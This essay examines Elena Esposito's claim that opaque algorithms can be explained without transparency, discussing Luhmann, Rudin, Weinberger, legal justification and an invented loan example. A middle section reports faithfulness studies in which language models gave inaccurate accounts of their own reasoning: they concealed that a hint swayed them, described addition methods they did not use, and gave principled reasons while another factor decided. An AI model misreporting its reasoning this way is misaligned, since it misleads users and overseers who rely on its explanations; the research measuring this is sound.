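# Elena Esposito on explaining opaque algorithms without transparency

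## Esposito's argument that opaque algorithms can be explained

Elena Esposito, a sociologist at the universities of Bielefeld and Bologna, argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (*Sociologica*, 2023) that a machine can explain its decisions to people even if nobody, including its programmers, understands how it reaches them. She has written on media, memory and financial markets, and now researches prediction by algorithms. According to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that interviewed her, she studied with the semiotician Umberto Eco and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose theory of communication she extends to machines.

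Esposito is mostly concerned with deep neural networks, which have many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. A feature of the input, such as an applicant's postcode, can play one part in an early layer and a different part in a later one, so an observer cannot identify a general chain of cause and effect. (Esposito describes the layers as working independently of each other. In a standard network each layer takes its input from the one before, but her conclusion does not depend on this.) The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend, which are the kind Esposito discusses,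 from those that a company merely keeps secret.

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of such models. Francisco Herrera (2025), who surveyed its application to large language models, describes it as an interface between the models' opaque reasoning and the people who rely on them in medicine, law and education. In much of the field's literature, designers must choose between a model that performs better and one that people can follow more easily. David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, argued in a *Wired* op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018), that requiring explanations could amount to "forcing the AI to be artificially stupid", a line Esposito quotes in both her article and her later book. Rudin, whom Esposito cites on this trade-off, rejects it as a general rule.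 Esposito instead leaves the opaque model as it is and asks what an explanation has to be.

Esposito's answer is part of a wider thesis, which she first set out in *Artificial Communication?* (2017) and expanded in a book, *Artificial Communication* (2022). She holds that recent algorithms succeed because their designers stopped trying to reproduce human thought and built machines that can take part in communication. She therefore prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence".

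### Luhmann against the transmission model

The common picture of communication goes back to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, whose *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) treats it as an engineering problem. A sender encodes a message, a noisy channel carries it, and a receiver decodes it. Shannon and Weaver left aside what the message means. Sociologists and semioticians who borrowed the model added meaning to it, so that communication succeeds when at least part of what the sender had in mind reaches the receiver. As Esposito points out in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this makes it hard to see how anyone could communicate with an algorithm, since it has nothing in mind to share.

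According to Luhmann, each participant in communication constructs their own information from what the other conveys, and no thoughts pass between them. Keenan and Sokol (2023) apply his theory to explainable AI in *Mind the Gap!* and describe his three elements of communication. Information is what someone selects from everything they might have conveyed. Utterance is the form in which they convey it. Understanding happens when an observer distinguishes the two and makes something meaningful of the difference. Esposito gave Fondazione Bassetti an everyday example. She can learn that the weather is fine by looking out of the window, but if her daughter tells her so, she also learns that her daughter wanted her to know.

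Understanding in this sense does not require agreement, and a reader who takes a text in a direction its author never thought of has still taken part in communication. Esposito says her own article succeeds if readers use it to produce their own thoughts, which will inevitably differ from hers. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a later paper on language models, observes that Esposito can include algorithms in communication without treating them as subjects because, in Luhmann's theory, the receiver completes the communication. Keenan and Sokol, who also draw on Luhmann, argue that a program that explains can only simulate communication, because it understands nothing. Esposito agrees that it understands nothing, but still calls it a communication partner if its contributions let people produce information that matters to them.

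Suppose a manager turns down an employee's request for a week off in July, and he asks her why. She answers that two colleagues are already away that week and the front desk needs three people. He can respond to this explanation by pointing out that one of the colleagues has changed her plans, asking for the following week, or taking the matter to someone more senior. The explanation doesn't describe the state of her brain or the train of thought that led to the refusal, which may have included a look at the calendar, a memory of last summer and some irritation at the late request. The employee would have little use for such a description anyway.

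### The argument step by step

Esposito first presented the *Sociologica* article at a conference in Bielefeld in June 2022. As she recounts in *Explaining Machines* (2023), her introduction to the published papers, the conference opened Constructing Explainability, a large German research centre whose members study how the parties to an explanation build it together.

1. Transparency is passive and explainability is active. Esposito takes this distinction from a 2020 survey of the field by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Herrera among them. A transparent system does nothing extra for its users. People with enough skill and information can simply see what it does and why, whether by following the procedure from input to output, by understanding its parts separately or by reworking the calculation themselves. An explainable system does do something extra: it has a procedure that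 supplies users with explanations. Its internal structure may remain obscure throughout, so a system can be explainable and opaque at once.

2. Human explanations disclose neither neurons nor thoughts. The manager can talk about her thoughts, but the employee knows of them only what she tells him and what he can infer from it. Esposito adds that this is fortunate, since it keeps people's minds private. In Luhmann's theory the opacity of the participants to each other is the normal condition of communication, and people have always explained themselves under that condition.

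3. What people offer one another instead are reformulations, fitted to the person who asks. Luhmann's phrase is "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity": a new communication restates an earlier one in a way that makes it easier for the other person to continue. Which restatement will do depends on the setting. Esposito borrows a list from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who sorted the reasons people give into conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts. If the head of personnel were to ask about the July refusal, the manager would probably drop the remark about the front desk and cite the leave policy, which is a code in Tilly's sense. Either reason comes after the decision. People act first and produce their explanations later, on request, by a process separate from the one that led them to act.

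4. People who demand more than this of machines apply a double standard. From a human decision-maker they accept descriptions and rationalisations. From an algorithm they demand an account of the very process that led to its conclusion. Esposito finds the same asymmetry in law, where, as Adrien Bibal and colleagues reported in 2021, requirements of explainability are stronger when a decision is fully automated. She proposes to abandon the double standard, on the ground that causes are notoriously hard to establish even for the human mind and harder still for something that works in a radically different way. It is enough, she holds, to obtain reasons that the user can understand.

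5. A machine therefore need only produce reformulations of its processes that answer the user's request and allow the kind of control that the context calls for. Different users will get different explanations, and with their help they can explore, verify or contest what the machine has done. Like the manager's reasons, these explanations can be post-hoc, which is to say that a separate process generates them after the decision, and in most cases they will contain information different from what the model used.

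If this is right, the trade-off between performance and transparency matters much less. The explanation comes after the model has produced its result, so it need not slow the model down or simplify it. Esposito even suggests that opacity can be a computational advantage, since designers who do not have to keep a model comprehensible can make it more accurate.

In her conclusion, Esposito uses "control" to mean that users can question the machine about its processes, its data or the parameters it uses, and get answers that take their latest question as input. It does not mean that they steer the model's calculations. Following the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, she calls this questioning meta-communication, or communication about communication. She quotes the media historian Philipp von Hilgers in support: "we do not need to know everything in order to control". That is surely true of most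 machines. Few drivers, for example, could say how their gearbox works. But in a footnote Esposito distinguishes machines that somebody can look inside from those that nobody can. Computer scientists used to call a program transparent when it worked so well that users forgot it was there, and nobody minded, because somebody could still look inside. When a machine is opaque to everyone, she writes, forgetting about it might mean giving up control.

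Esposito's argument depends mostly on the comparison with people. Her account of human explanation is descriptive and, on the whole, hard to dispute, since nobody inspects the manager's neurons. But her conclusion is about what ought to satisfy people when a machine has made the decision. To reach it, she needs to show that asking more of machines is a double standard, with no relevant difference between people and machines to justify it. Someone who thinks there is such a difference can accept everything she says about managers and employees and still reject her conclusion about algorithms.

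### When an explanation succeeds

According to Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. The manager's answer meets this test if the employee can reply that one of his colleagues will be back after all.

This test is lenient in that it covers what the recipient can do next but not how the decision came about. The manager's answer would pass even if her real motive had been dislike of the man. Esposito would not be surprised, since she counts rationalisations among the things people ordinarily accept from one another.

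In another respect the test is quite demanding. A bare "your application was unsuccessful" fails it because it gives the applicant nothing to respond to. A complete printout of a network's connection strengths also fails, because nobody could reply to it even though it hides nothing. Here Esposito has a good point against those who equate explanation with disclosure, and she cites the media scholar Taina Bucher, who warns that too much information may keep people from understanding. Esposito also asks that an explanation let communication continue in a "controlled, non-arbitrary way". That sounds like a further condition that might rule out the manager's pretext, but she does not say what would make an explanation arbitrary.

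Esposito concedes at the end of the article that a successful explanation shows only that users can make sense of what the machine conveys to them. They may still use its results wrongly, and the social consequences may still be bad. Explainable AI, she writes, does not guarantee responsible AI. She considers responsible use an important and entirely open question that lies outside the field of explainable AI.

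Esposito concedes that people may understand an explanation and then act badly on the result. She does not list among the limits of her view the possibility that people understand an explanation that misdescribes what the model did. She has already accepted that explanations may differ from the model's processes, and she treats this as a normal feature of explaining.

### What the 2024 book adds

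*Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* (2024), whose title means "communication with incomprehensible machines", grew out of public lectures that Esposito gave in Graz in November 2023, when chatbots had already brought her subject to general attention. Chapter 10, on the opacity of algorithms, restates the argument in four pages. It repeats Luhmann's formula about reformulations and the points that nobody needs to disclose their neurons and that people construct explanations after the fact. It omits Tilly's list, the discussion of European law and the concession about responsible use. Esposito also drops the term "double standard" but keeps the idea, remarking that, strictly speaking, things are no different with human beings.

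The chapter begins with a more practical worry than the article does. Algorithms make mistakes and reproduce prejudices, and people who know this want to check the results and find out how they came about. Esposito then says, more bluntly than elsewhere, that if "explanation" means a procedure that enables human observers to understand what the machine does and why, explaining deep-learning algorithms is hopeless (*hoffnungslos*). She says the processes of recent algorithms are by their nature incomprehensible to human intelligence. This leaves very little room for exceptions or progress, whereas her earlier article said only that human observers often cannot reconstruct a machine's output.

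The statement is conditional, however. Esposito rejects one meaning of "explanation" to make room for another. Readers of the article may still be puzzled by the book, because the article's abstract says explanations will enable people to understand "what has been done and why", which is almost exactly what the book calls hopeless. The two passages are consistent only because the abstract adds in parentheses that people will understand these things "from their perspective". In this sense, the employee understands the refusal when it makes sense to him as a colleague with holiday plans. He does not need to understand the process that produced it, and Esposito thinks nobody can if that process is a deep network.

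In both texts Esposito says that users will be able to verify what the machine has done. This promise fits less well with her argument, because verification would seem to require a dependable connection between the explanation and the machine's operations, beyond the user making sense of a decision from their own perspective. The chapter does not say what that connection is.

Esposito later extends the comparison with human minds in *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026). She argues that the opacity of algorithms is "not necessarily an obstacle", since society developed ever more complex ways of handling information through relationships between people's minds, which are also black boxes. She acknowledges that language models differ from minds in that they have access to the world only through their data, and any empathy they display is simulated. The new element, in her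 view, is how people and machines deal with the opacity, and what follows from that.

### Weinberger's plea for inexplicability

Weinberger, the source of the line about artificial stupidity, also has an essay in the same issue of *Sociologica*. He and Esposito both think that models nobody can understand are too useful to give up, and that weakening them to make them understandable would be a mistake, but they draw different conclusions from this.

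Weinberger's earlier proposal was about governance. As Quartz reported in *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he suggested that the public should debate what a system should optimise, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, rather than its inner workings. Society can settle such questions without expert knowledge of neural networks, and regulators can then look at how the system performs as a whole.

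In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), Weinberger makes a metaphysical argument. He says Western culture treats the world as something to master, and values explanations both as a means of control and as proof that humans are entitled to that control. In that view, anything inexplicable looks like a failure. But daily life is full of events whose causes are too tangled for anyone to unravel. Nobody can fully explain why a restaurant has run out of aubergine parmigiana, for example, even though scientists can predict to within minutes when a probe will pass Pluto. Machine learning handles such tangled events well because it extracts probabilities from great numbers of tiny relationships. Weinberger concludes that when a model works and no one knows how, it has sometimes found something true but too complex to explain, because the world itself is a black box.

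Weinberger still wants research on explainable AI to continue. He notes that investigators can detect some kinds of bias by changing the inputs and comparing the results, even if they don't know what introduced the bias. Like Esposito, he thinks explanations are tools and that a good one suits its purpose. But he applies a slightly different standard, writing that an explanation has to be accurate enough for the task that motivates it, while Esposito asks whether the recipient can respond.

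They differ more sharply over control. Esposito thinks control is the point of explaining anything, and she wants to show that people can have it even when algorithms are opaque. Weinberger hopes that living with inexplicable machines will weaken people's attachment to control. They also disagree about why the machines are incomprehensible. In chapter 11 of her book, Esposito wonders whether there might be nothing in them to understand, because the machines themselves do not understand. Weinberger thinks they may contain more than a human mind can take in. If a model turns down someone's loan application, Weinberger's proposal gives the applicant a say, along with everyone else, in what lending systems should aim at, while Esposito's gives the applicant an explanation of the refusal and a chance to argue with it.

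## Explanation methods and whether they match what the model did

Esposito relies on post-hoc methods and briefly lists several, such as simplifications, examples and maps of the most important inputs. Two common methods are the local surrogate model and the counterfactual explanation. An invented loan refusal shows how programmers make each one and what can go wrong.

### A loan refusal explained in two ways

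A bank's opaque model refuses a loan to a woman who earns €2,300 a month, has missed one payment in the past two years and lives in postcode A. Nobody at the bank knows that the model refuses everyone in postcode A. In postcode B, it refuses only people with three or more missed payments. It ignores income.

To make a local surrogate, the bank's programmers collect cases close to hers, either by altering her details or by taking similar applications from the files. They run each case through the model, then fit a much simpler model to the resulting decisions, usually giving more weight to the closest cases. They offer this simple model as the explanation. LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools, work this way. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, both tools assume that the inputs' effects add up, and are meant to predict the opaque model's behaviour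 in a small region around the case.

A single cut-off is enough here. The bank lets the surrogate use income and missed payments but leaves out postcode, since applicants can do little about where they live. The programmers take ten similar past applications and find that the best available rule is to refuse anyone who earns less than €2,500.

| Monthly income | Missed payments | Postcode | Model's decision | Income rule |
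|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 1 | A | refuse | refuse |
| €2,100 | 0 | A | refuse | refuse |
| €2,200 | 2 | A | refuse | refuse |
| €2,300 | 0 | A | refuse | refuse |
| €2,400 | 1 | A | refuse | refuse |
| €2,600 | 1 | A | refuse | approve |
| €2,500 | 0 | B | approve | approve |
| €2,600 | 2 | B | approve | approve |
| €2,700 | 1 | B | approve | approve |
| €2,800 | 0 | B | approve | approve |

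The surrogate agrees with the model in nine of the ten cases. It matches this often because people in postcode A mostly earn less than people in postcode B, so income usually indicates postcode. A rule based on postcode would have matched all ten.

A counterfactual, as Keenan and Sokol define it, states how the outcome would have differed if some aspect of the situation had been different. To find one, the programmers alter the woman's application, run each version through the model and keep the smallest change that reverses the decision. They have to decide beforehand what counts as small, since €200 and a house move have no common unit. The model still rejects her application at €2,500 a month and at €4,000. Removing the missed payment makes no difference. When the programmers change only the postcode, the model approves the loan. They have therefore learned, without opening the model,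 that she would have got the loan if she had lived in postcode B. They still don't know how the model combines its inputs, or that missed payments affect its decisions in postcode B.

Suppose the bank gives her the surrogate's explanation, that her income is below €2,500. She replies that the bank has overlooked a regular bonus, which brings her income to €2,550, and encloses her payslips. By Esposito's test the explanation has succeeded, because she understood it well enough to respond and object. The bank corrects the figure, but the model's result is still a refusal. She has used her appeal to dispute the income figure and has never raised the objection that mattered, that the bank turns people down because of where they live.

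### Rudin's objection and Zerilli's reply

Cynthia Rudin raised a general objection like this in the 2019 journal version of her paper against explaining black boxes. She argued that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where. Even when its output matches the model's, it may use different inputs, as the income rule does. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted developers to start with models that people can read. With a short scoring sheet, the woman could see whether her postcode lowered her score.

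In 2019, Rudin denied that readable models are generally less accurate than complex ones. She was mainly discussing data in meaningful columns, such as credit records, where she found that simple models often do about as well once someone has prepared the data carefully. Her argument is less useful for today's large language models, which take in free text and have no readable substitute of similar ability. It still looks very strong for a loan decision with three inputs.

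The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues had already raised the charge of a double standard in a 2018 article that Esposito cites. Zerilli later answered Rudin directly in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He grants that the field often puts ease of understanding ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism, but thinks this is broadly right. People justify even official decisions by citing beliefs and desires. A judge might explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believes the offender is remorseful and wants to see him rehabilitated. Zerilli also counts both human beings and deep networks among the systems too complex for anyone to follow. He borrows Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing chess against a computer does better to assume that it wants to win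 than to study its circuits.

But Zerilli requires an explanation to have the familiar form of a reason and also to enable people to track the system's behaviour. Esposito leaves out the second requirement. The income explanation has the right form, but anyone who uses it to predict what the model will do with a higher income gets the answer wrong. Zerilli therefore has grounds to reject it, even though it passes Esposito's test.

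There is evidence for the charge of a double standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A loan officer might sincerely cite income after reacting to an address. However, the bank can rerun the woman's application through its model as often as it likes, changing only the postcode, while a loan officer would remember the first file. It is hardly a double standard to ask more of the model when it is so much easier to check.

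### Tests of language models' stated reasons

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a language model explains its own decision, the explanation comes from a further computation, which starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information that led to the answer, so the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision, even though the same system produced both.

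A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be very different from what it did. In 2025, researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had learned to add in some other way. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds round as it rises, and seem to add using a procedure the researchers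 call the "Clock" algorithm.

Other researchers test explanations without examining the model's internals. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning ought to mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models given such hints used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that the computation behind the explanation may never have used the hint, or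 may have used it without mentioning it, and that the omission fits both possibilities equally well. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which is true.

Hint tests also become less informative as newer models stop falling for hints. Mayne and colleagues therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

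gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations carry some information about how they decide, though far from all of it. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

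One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between letting a car kill four men by doing nothing and swerving into four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. As in the loan example, the model gave a respectable reason, but a different factor apparently tipped the decision. This case was not typical. In a task about predicting people's income, Mayne and colleagues found that changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. They also warn that their score is an average, which may give too little assurance where the worst case matters. An average is of little use to a woman who wants to know whether the explanation of her own loan decision is accurate.

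Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, deliberately repeated the test that she had run by accident with her payslips. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, then named one they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that kind of fact and asked again. As a control, she added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. With three models and four options, cases where only the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected candidate outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The same comparison showed no reliable effect with three other models, or with six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained what the model said was missing.

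More capable models may explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks how often the changes that models propose to an input alter their answers, and reports that this rate rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues find that size helps weak models but see no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. The two studies measure different things, which is a common difficulty in this research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

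### Looking inside a "hopeless" case

In one way these findings fit Esposito's account well. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is a reformulation in her sense, because a separate process produced it on request, in a form the user could follow and check. Carrying the 1 is also a correct way to add 36 and 59. But a user who wanted to know how Claude adds has learned something false, and researchers discovered this by looking inside the model. For two-digit addition, they have made a good start on the kind of explanation that Esposito dismisses as hopeless in her 2024 book.

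Researchers have not got much further with whole models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Since 2024 researchers have used these methods to extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters. Yet the survey opens with an admission that people do not understand how neural networks work, and it describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Esposito's "hopeless" is therefore too strong but not absurd as a description of whole models in 2026. Her claim that the processes are incomprehensible by nature is much harder to defend, since researchers now understand some of them.

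Some researchers hope that models can help explain themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal processes do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format while another model has to translate it, and so is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This dispute hardly matters for Esposito's purposes. If training can bring a model's account closer to its computation, the two need not differ as much as they did in the addition example.

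Esposito could drop the word "hopeless" without much weakening the rest of her argument. Experts who understand the computation would still have to reformulate it for everyone else, because hardly anyone who asks why the answer is 95 wants to hear about a helix. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take a position quite close to hers. They want researchers to judge a language model's explanations partly by whether people can use them to make decisions, and they suggest treating the explanations as arguments to weigh. But they insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

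### Explanation as dialogue

Esposito's remedy for an unsatisfactory explanation is to let the user ask again. An example in her 2024 book shows how little this may achieve. A user asks a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, because no prime up to its square root (about 99) divides it. The bot answers that it is not prime because 97 and 101 divide it, but gives their product as 9797, not 9791. The user asks if it is sure, and the bot apologises and declares 9791 prime. When the user asks once more, the bot apologises again and gives 97 and 101 as factors again.

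Esposito concludes that the algorithm is never convinced of any answer and merely follows the user's latest cue. That seems right, but it is awkward for her account of control. The bot takes each new question as input, as she requires, and the user understands every answer well enough to object to it, but objecting doesn't show him which answer is right. He can find that out only by doing the arithmetic himself. Newer models seldom get such easy sums wrong, but someone refused a loan can't check the decision by doing arithmetic.

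Esposito first presented her argument at the opening conference of Constructing Explainability, a research centre at Bielefeld and Paderborn that studies how such dialogues could work better. She acknowledges the centre's support in her article. The German Research Foundation gave the centre more than €14 million for its first phase. According to Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025), about €14 million more will pay for a second phase of three and a half years from January 2026. Esposito also co-wrote *Explanations as a Social Practice* (2021) with nineteen others, led by Katharina Rohlfing. In its framework, as Keenan and Sokol describe it, the explainer monitors what the other person has understood and adjusts its help accordingly.

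The centre, officially TRR 318, reports from its first phase that explanations are effective only if they consider the recipient's perspective, and its second phase focuses on the context in which people ask for them. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* connects this work with the right to contest an AI system's output and repeats the complaint that developers' needs have shaped the field more than users'. This work should help designers communicate explanations, but it won't help the loan applicant if the explanation they communicate is the income rule.

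Studies of users suggest that this danger is real. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Fan and colleagues add that such explanations can make errors harder to notice. But Keenan and Sokol mention participants in a 2022 study who felt they had too little information to trust that an explanation was fair, and users of working systems who ignored or rejected the explanations they got. Keenan and Sokol attribute such rejections to poor communication.

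Keenan and Sokol use Luhmann's three elements of communication as a guide to design. Information is what the explaining program selects from the model's operations, and utterance is the chart or sentence that presents it. Understanding depends on the recipient and their institution, as when a doctor reads a prediction in the light of the hospital's protocols. Keenan and Sokol follow Esposito closely here and adopt her term "artificial communication", but they disagree with her about whether a machine can be a communication partner. They place computers in the environment of communication, along with screens and loudspeakers. Neither the explaining program nor the model can "change its mind", and designers therefore have to foresee the questions people will ask and build in ways for the communication to continue.

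The dispute is partly about words, but Keenan and Sokol's view makes it easier to see who is responsible for a bad explanation, because somebody designed the program that selected the information. They accept Luhmann's theory of communication but still care about faithfulness, and they worry more than Esposito does about whether the selection is right. They warn that post-hoc methods often cannot guarantee correct explanations and may mislead, and they note the preference for models that are transparent by design when the stakes are high.

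A dialogue could have helped the woman with the payslips if the answers came from the model itself rather than the surrogate. Suppose she asks whether €2,500 a month would have been enough. A program that uses the surrogate will answer yes, and will keep misleading her if she asks more questions. If the program instead runs the altered application through the model, it will answer no, and she may well ask about her postcode next.

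## Legal reasoning, ambiguity and machine-written justifications

If the woman finds out about her postcode and takes the bank to court, the judge will also have to give written grounds for the decision, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. In *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito (2021) asks whether a machine could write such grounds. At one level, she sees no harm in the machine's opacity. At another, she fears that machine-written justifications would be too precise and harder to challenge than a judge's.

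### Reasons without motives

A judge may form a view of a case from a witness's manner in the first ten minutes of a hearing, then spend a month checking whether the law supports it. The judgment gives only the legal reasons that justify the result. Esposito cites the Italian legal theorists Damiano Canale and Giovanni Tuzet on this point, along with Luhmann, who wrote in 1966 that it is enough to regulate how officials present a decision, and not how they produce it. She argues that if judges don't have to disclose how they reached a decision, the law need not require this of algorithms either, provided that the algorithm can produce comprehensible legal reasons for its result.

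Some jurists disagree. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue that administrative law looks for motivating reasons, the considerations an official actually took into account. People can ask the official about these and examine the answer. An opaque model has no motives, so in their view it cannot give reasons of the right kind. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that an official's motives are as inaccessible as a model's workings and may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. On their account, an official who explains a decision speaks for the institution and reconstructs its reasons rather than her own. If a machine can do this as well as she can, they think its lack of motives doesn't matter. They add that people's habit of rationalising is a major reason why the law demands reviewable explanations.

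Slosser and Olsen seem right about what a judgment has to contain, but readers also treat a judgment as evidence of how the judge reached it. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) point out that a cogent opinion used to be a fairly reliable sign that somebody had worked through the issues, much as a good exam script showed that a student knew the course. Language models have made both inferences unreliable, because they can write persuasive legal prose for whatever result the user asks for. They imagine a judge who lets her pet octopus pick the winner and then writes a formally adequate opinion. Once people found out, the decision would no longer count as legal reasoning, however good the opinion was, whereas a mathematical proof would still be a proof even if it had come to its author in a vision.

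The octopus is awkward for Esposito's first level because it concerns how the decision is produced, and she asks only about how it is presented. Yet the law does regulate production to some extent. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company has to withdraw, even if she would have written a flawless judgment. Opacity alone may not rule out a court's use of a machine, but the court would need some other assurance that the stated reasons had something to do with the result. Eric Posner, a law professor who lectured on AI judges in April 2026, said it was unclear whether the reasons language models give are what produced their decisions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The faithfulness tests in the previous section suggest that his doubt is justified.

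Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, concludes that AI judges are undesirable in principle, whatever assurances are offered, because even a machine that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Slosser and Olsen would presumably answer that the syntax doesn't matter if the reasons are good.

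### Why legal argument needs ambiguity

Esposito's second level starts with the history of print. When people copied texts by hand, their glosses and comments became part of the text, which changed as it passed from reader to reader. Print fixed the wording, so readers in different circumstances had to adapt the text by interpreting it, and a single text acquired many readings, all open to challenge. Esposito takes this history from Luhmann and from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who regards freedom of interpretation as the foundation of the modern rule of law. Judges who interpret statutes by the law's own criteria do not have to follow the wishes of whoever holds political power.

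Judges who work with rules and precedents that often conflict cannot justify their decisions by complete logical derivation, and Esposito says they do not need to. Their justifications have to convince and avoid visible inconsistencies. For Luhmann, it is enough if a justification "convinces everyone that it has convinced its author". Much of it can stay vague, which Esposito considers a strength. She calls a legal text ambiguous when it is open to more than one reasonable interpretation. A losing party who wants to dispute the judge's interpretation needs to offer another.

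*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car insurance policy that covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)". An accident damages the owner's satellite navigation device while it is in the car. If an accessory is anything that helps someone use a car, the policy covers the device. If an accessory has to belong to the car, as a roof rack does, the policy may not cover the device, because the owner also takes it on country walks.

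Suppose a judge finds for the owner because the device "served the car's journeys". This could mean that the manufacturer made the device for drivers, or that it was in use on the day. If it was switched off in the glove compartment, the insurer can take the second reading and use the judge's own words to appeal. Suppose instead that a rule-based program decides the claim and gives its grounds in full: an accessory is any object that draws power from the car, the device drew power from the car, and so the policy covers it. The insurer can reply that the device was running on its own battery. According to Esposito, only objections of this kind remain. The program has described formal steps, one of which may be wrong, but it has not interpreted the clause, so the insurer has no interpretation to dispute. Paradoxically, she writes, the machine has to explain "too much, and too precisely".

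This goes too far. The program's definition of an accessory is itself an interpretation of the clause, and a poor one, since it leaves out the roof rack. Someone chose that definition, and the insurer can argue that it misreads the policy. This argument requires the policy to be ambiguous, but not the explanation. A precise explanation helps the insurer because it shows exactly which reading to attack. Esposito is more convincing when she warns that arguments about why a decision-maker preferred one reading to another might lose their standing in practice. That would happen if courts came to treat the definition as a technical part of the program and forgot that someone had chosen it.

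### The exchange with Cabitza

A reply by Federico Cabitza, of the University of Milan-Bicocca, published with Esposito's article, suggests why a court might forget this. Following the French writer Éric Sadin, he describes an "alethic stance" (from the Greek word for truth), in which people take a computation's output to be more neutral and objective than anything a person could produce. He says a machine-learning system typically produces a probability, which a threshold fixed in advance turns into a category such as guilty or innocent. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 appear on the screen as the same category.

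Cabitza thinks explanations can make this worse. His "white box paradox" is that a system that explains itself is more convincing, and so misleads people more effectively when it is wrong. He mentions deliberate inefficiencies that would make users warier, but he puts more hope in persuading people to stop regarding these systems as agents they can communicate with. He would rather call them a necessarily distorting medium through which people look at the past cases in the training data.

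Esposito replied that she agreed and that she too wanted to shift attention from how machines work to how people relate to them. She took his warning about excessive explanation to be the same as her own, but the two are rather different. She fears explanations so precise that nobody can interpret them, whereas he fears that people won't try to interpret an explanation if it is convincing enough. An eloquent, slightly vague justification would therefore ease her worry but aggravate his. She also didn't address his denial that people communicate with machines at all, though this dispute is partly about words, since he uses "communication" to mean something that requires intention and understanding.

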